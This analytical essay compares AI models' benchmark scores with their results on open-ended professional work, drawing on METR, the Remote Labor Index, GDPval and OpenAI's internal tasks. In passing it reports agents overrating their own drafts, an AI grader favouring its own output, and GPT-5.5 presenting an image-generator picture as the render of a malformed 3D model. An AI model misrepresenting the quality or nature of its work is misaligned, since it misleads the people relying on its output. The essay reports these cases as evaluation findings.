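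With only 11 tasks, even the 17-point gap between the two leading models is uncertain. If the difference between them varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks the two models in the opposite order, using 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although Kan and colleagues consider it bad at software engineering. Which model is better therefore seems to depend on the type of professional work.

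### Judgement tasks at METR and research tasks at OpenAI

METR's November update found a similar contrast between growing time horizons and weak results on some tasks that require judgement. Kinniment and colleagues gave models several such tasks from AI research. In one, the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

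The first result is weak evidence about the trend, because two models of very different ability could both produce no useful designs. The second measures the narrower skill of recognising a good argument without having to write one. A model that is poor at this will also be poor at reviewing its own drafts.

An earlier METR experiment graded the same work in two ways. In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the automatic tests on 38 percent of the tasks. METR's reviewers then judged the code as a whole, as a project's maintainers would, and found none of it ready to use as it stood. Even the code that passed had faults, such as poor quality or missing tests for the new code. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to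 fix a passing solution, about a third of the time the whole task would take.

That agent is now old, and newer ones do better against a similar standard. The best model that Artificial Analysis tested on FrontierCode 2.0, where the code also has to be acceptable to a maintainer, scored 46 percent. The two sets of tasks differ, so the rise from 0 to 46 percent does not measure progress on the same work, but it is hard to explain without real improvement.

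OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents working inside the company finished research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. The agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

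The success rate doubled in seven months. The October figure implies that agents complete tasks of a few hours about half the time, compared with tasks of about a working week in METR's tests. The tasks in a company's own record are real, but its staff choose which ones to hand over, and OpenAI is also judging its own product. The record understates progress if staff give agents harder work as the models improve, and overstates it if they learn which tasks suit the agents.

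### The Remote Labor Index

The clearest trend on open-ended work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects from professional freelancers, such as 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, half of the projects took the freelancers more than 11.5 hours. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

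| Date | Leading agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| About October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Scale Labs listed GPT-6 Astra just behind Opus 5.5, at 20.8 percent. The last result in the table comes from Anthropic's own comparison, which accompanied *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) notes that the leading rate has doubled about every three months but warns against extending this pace to 2030, because the score cannot exceed 100 percent. The rate could double only once more from 41.3 percent.

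Log-odds are a better basis for extrapolation. They rose by about 0.27 a month from October 2025 to June 2026, and at about the same rate from June to November. On this measure, progress has been steady. The larger gains in points occurred only because scores were on the steep part of the S-curve, where the same rise in log-odds adds more points.

However, the test conditions improved along with the models. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. For the June results, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. The researchers also added a second agent that criticises each draft as a demanding client would, because agents tend to overrate their own work. Part of the increase from 2.5 to 15.8 percent therefore came from the better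 set-up. Fable 5's larger budget could also explain some of its lead over Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3 percent with a third of the budget.

At launch, evaluators judged 45.6 percent of the failed projects to be of poor quality and 35.7 percent to be incomplete. Some had files that did not open, or showed a house that looked different from one view to the next. By June, the work looked much better but was still not of professional quality. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked convincing, but a closer look at the 3D model showed crude prongs around the stone. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

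The index judges AI work against a professional's, but it has no human baseline in the usual sense because nobody has reported how often a second professional, working from the same brief, would match the first. Different designers produce different logos, and evaluators might prefer the original to a competent alternative. If a second freelancer would pass only 80 percent of the time, scores could level off around 80 percent for reasons unrelated to AI. The index also excludes projects that involve talking to the client, which is a large part of many freelance jobs.

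### How far to trust the grading

The Remote Labor Index uses a majority vote of three evaluators and reports 94.4 percent agreement among them. High agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3 percent of projects would agree on 94 percent of them. The best model now passes about 40 percent of the projects, so evaluators have many more close decisions to make, and their agreement on those would be more informative.

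The evaluators also know which work is the AI's, since their task is to compare it with the professional's. They may grade AI more strictly because they distrust it, or more leniently because its progress impresses them. At Epoch AI and METR, staff judge how well a machine does their own jobs. They know the work, so they can judge it well, but their standards may include habits that an outside client would not care about. Graders could guard against bias by mixing human and AI work without labels and scoring both against the same criteria. With only a handful of graders, one person's taste can also shift the result.

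Replacing people with AI graders does not solve these problems. The Center for AI Safety built an agent to judge Remote Labor Index projects and calibrated it so that it accepted about 3 percent of the work of four earlier models, as people had. It then judged two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

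The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overestimated the newest ones. An analyst who relied on it would have reported almost three times as much automation as there was. A judge has to open the 3D project and inspect it to notice that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was fake, and this requires the same skill with professional software that the models lack when they do the work themselves.

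OpenAI found a similar but smaller problem with GDPval, its collection of professional tasks. The automatic grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. Kan and colleagues also criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, because they expect AI to have its largest effects in a few fields. In October, Artificial Analysis dropped its version of GDPval from its main index.

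### Why the gap arises

Open-ended work usually differs from a benchmark in several ways at once. The instructions are vaguer, people grade the result, important facts are missing or scattered, and the job is long. Developers have also trained models mostly on tasks whose results a program can check. The most useful evidence comes from comparisons in which only one of these things changes.

METR's experiment with 18 programming tasks is the best example of how grading affects scores, because the reviewers judged the same code that had passed the automatic tests. The drop in the success rate, from 38 percent under the tests to zero under review, must therefore come from the grading. An automatic test covers only the requirements that someone wrote down in advance, while a reviewer also notices whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. The AI judge's mistakes on the Remote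 Labor Index also show the effect of grading, since the people and the AI judged the same files.

Length alone does not explain the gap. Cotra describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run), jobs that would take people many weeks or months. The results were not perfect, but the agents did much better than their measured time horizons would suggest. These jobs are long, but they are very precisely specified, and the agent can test its work as it goes. On the Remote Labor Index, the models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. They finished some digital art in minutes but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. However, the projects come from different fields, so length may still matter within each field.

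METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also distinguishes the length of a task from the kind of work it involves. When progress was easy to verify, as in finding security flaws or making code run faster, agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker when the work required strategic judgement or anticipating what an opponent would do.

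In vaguely specified work, the person giving the instructions often does not know what to ask. In one of the 50 simulated tax jobs in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a client called Anna asks whether selling her home in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. An agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but did not mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about August 2027. The agent would have received full marks under an answer key for Anna's question, although a good accountant would have warned her about the deadline. Surge AI sells data and evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing such weaknesses, but the example is easy to verify.

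Missing context is harder to separate from poor judgement. Epoch AI gave the models about as much context as a new employee would have, and they still failed. This suggests a lack of information was not the whole problem, but the models had to match the work of people who had been there longer and probably had more context. A cleaner experiment would give several models and several new employees the same job, once with a short brief and once with everything an experienced colleague knows. If the models matched the new employees only with the full brief, missing context would be the main cause of their failures.

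Models can score much lower on realistic jobs than on short exam questions, even when the results can be verified. Agents' Last Exam contains long professional tasks with verifiable outcomes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93 percent on GPQA Diamond when another model answered the questions it refused, but passed 23 percent of the Agents' Last Exam tasks that it attempted itself. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists results for a later version with 122 public tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest pass rate, 46 percent, and an average score of 77 percent, which includes partial credit.

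Another comparison comes from Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that takes many linked decisions to win. The rules are fixed and each game ends in a clear win or loss, so neither vague instructions nor human grading can lower the score. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of its games at the basic difficulty but only 17 percent at the hardest. Top human players win an estimated 85 percent at that level. Some of the models' weakness on real work may come from difficulty planning over many steps, although one game is limited evidence.

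The effect of training is the least tested of these explanations. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. A developer could use an AI model as the grader, but training would then pass on the grader's poor judgement. If the grader prefers its own work to better work by people, as Epoch AI found, training may strengthen the habits that need correcting. No one has published the comparison needed to measure the effect of training. A developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with extra practice on checkable tasks and one with an equal amount on expert-graded work, and give both the same open-ended tests.

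This explanation alone may not account for OpenAI's record. Programming is among the fields with the most automatic checks, yet writing code to serve models was one of the agents' weaker areas. That work may depend on internal systems absent from the training data, or it may simply be difficult.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) gives a user's impression of the model's remaining weaknesses, based on trying it before its release. Mollick calls it "almost" AGI, meaning nearly as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. The model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer mainly because of simple errors or invented facts, so the gaps are harder to describe and to test with an answer key.

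### A chasm or a lag

Researchers disagree about what the gap means for the future. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to improve quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on METR's judgement tasks was unsurprising, and welcomed the move toward more creative evaluations.

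Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that this view rests on confusing being worse at something with improving slowly. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. Verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on such tasks but take longer, and skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. Todd argues that four more years of existing trends would make AI superhuman at many hard-to-verify tasks.

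The two sides agree that the gap is large, and scores on both kinds of task are rising. They disagree about whether the gap will close, and a comparison in percentage points can't settle that. Suppose the log-odds of success rise by 2 a year in both fields, but open-ended work is always exactly two years behind:

| Year | Verifiable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.2% | 12 |
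| 2 | 50% | 2% | 48 |
| 3 | 88% | 12% | 76 |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 88% | 12 |

Open-ended and verifiable scores seem to diverge in the first three years. The gap closes in the last two, although open-ended scores lag by two years throughout. A real divergence would have to appear as a growing lag, for example if the time open-ended scores take to reach a level that verifiable ones have already passed grows from one year to three.

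The evidence so far mostly suggests a lag, but not consistently. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year, and success on OpenAI's research tasks doubled in seven months. At Epoch AI, the best average rose from 65 percent in October to 82 in November, but that gain came only from Anthropic's models. GPT-6 Astra averaged 65 percent in October and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged the same in November, even though the newer model scores about 5 points higher on the index, where it roughly ties with Fable 5.2. Benchmark results improved here without any improvement in open-ended work, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect. A difference between two rounds with so few tasks could also be chance.

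None of these series measures the kind of judgement that Todd concedes may be improving more slowly. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index require taste, but a client has already decided what to make. METR's task of designing evaluations is closer to choosing what is worth making, or which experiment would settle a question, and METR reported a result of zero on it.

To measure the delay, researchers would need to score the same work with both automatic checks and human judges. They could run tests on code that models from 2024 to 2026 wrote for the same programming tasks, then have maintainers decide what to accept without knowing which model wrote it. If the models' acceptance rate reaches 50 percent a constant number of months after their test pass rate does, there is a lag. The same method would work for research plans if experts ranked plans by old models, new models and people together.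 Every model would need a comparable budget and harness, and the task set would have to keep the tasks that models had already learned to do.

The Remote Labor Index will provide an earlier, rougher test. If the log-odds of the best automation rate keep rising at the past year's pace, the rate will reach about 73 percent in April 2027. If it stayed near 45 percent while results on verifiable tasks kept improving, that would support the idea of a chasm. To interpret a plateau near 80 percent, researchers would first have to find out how often a second freelancer matches the original one.
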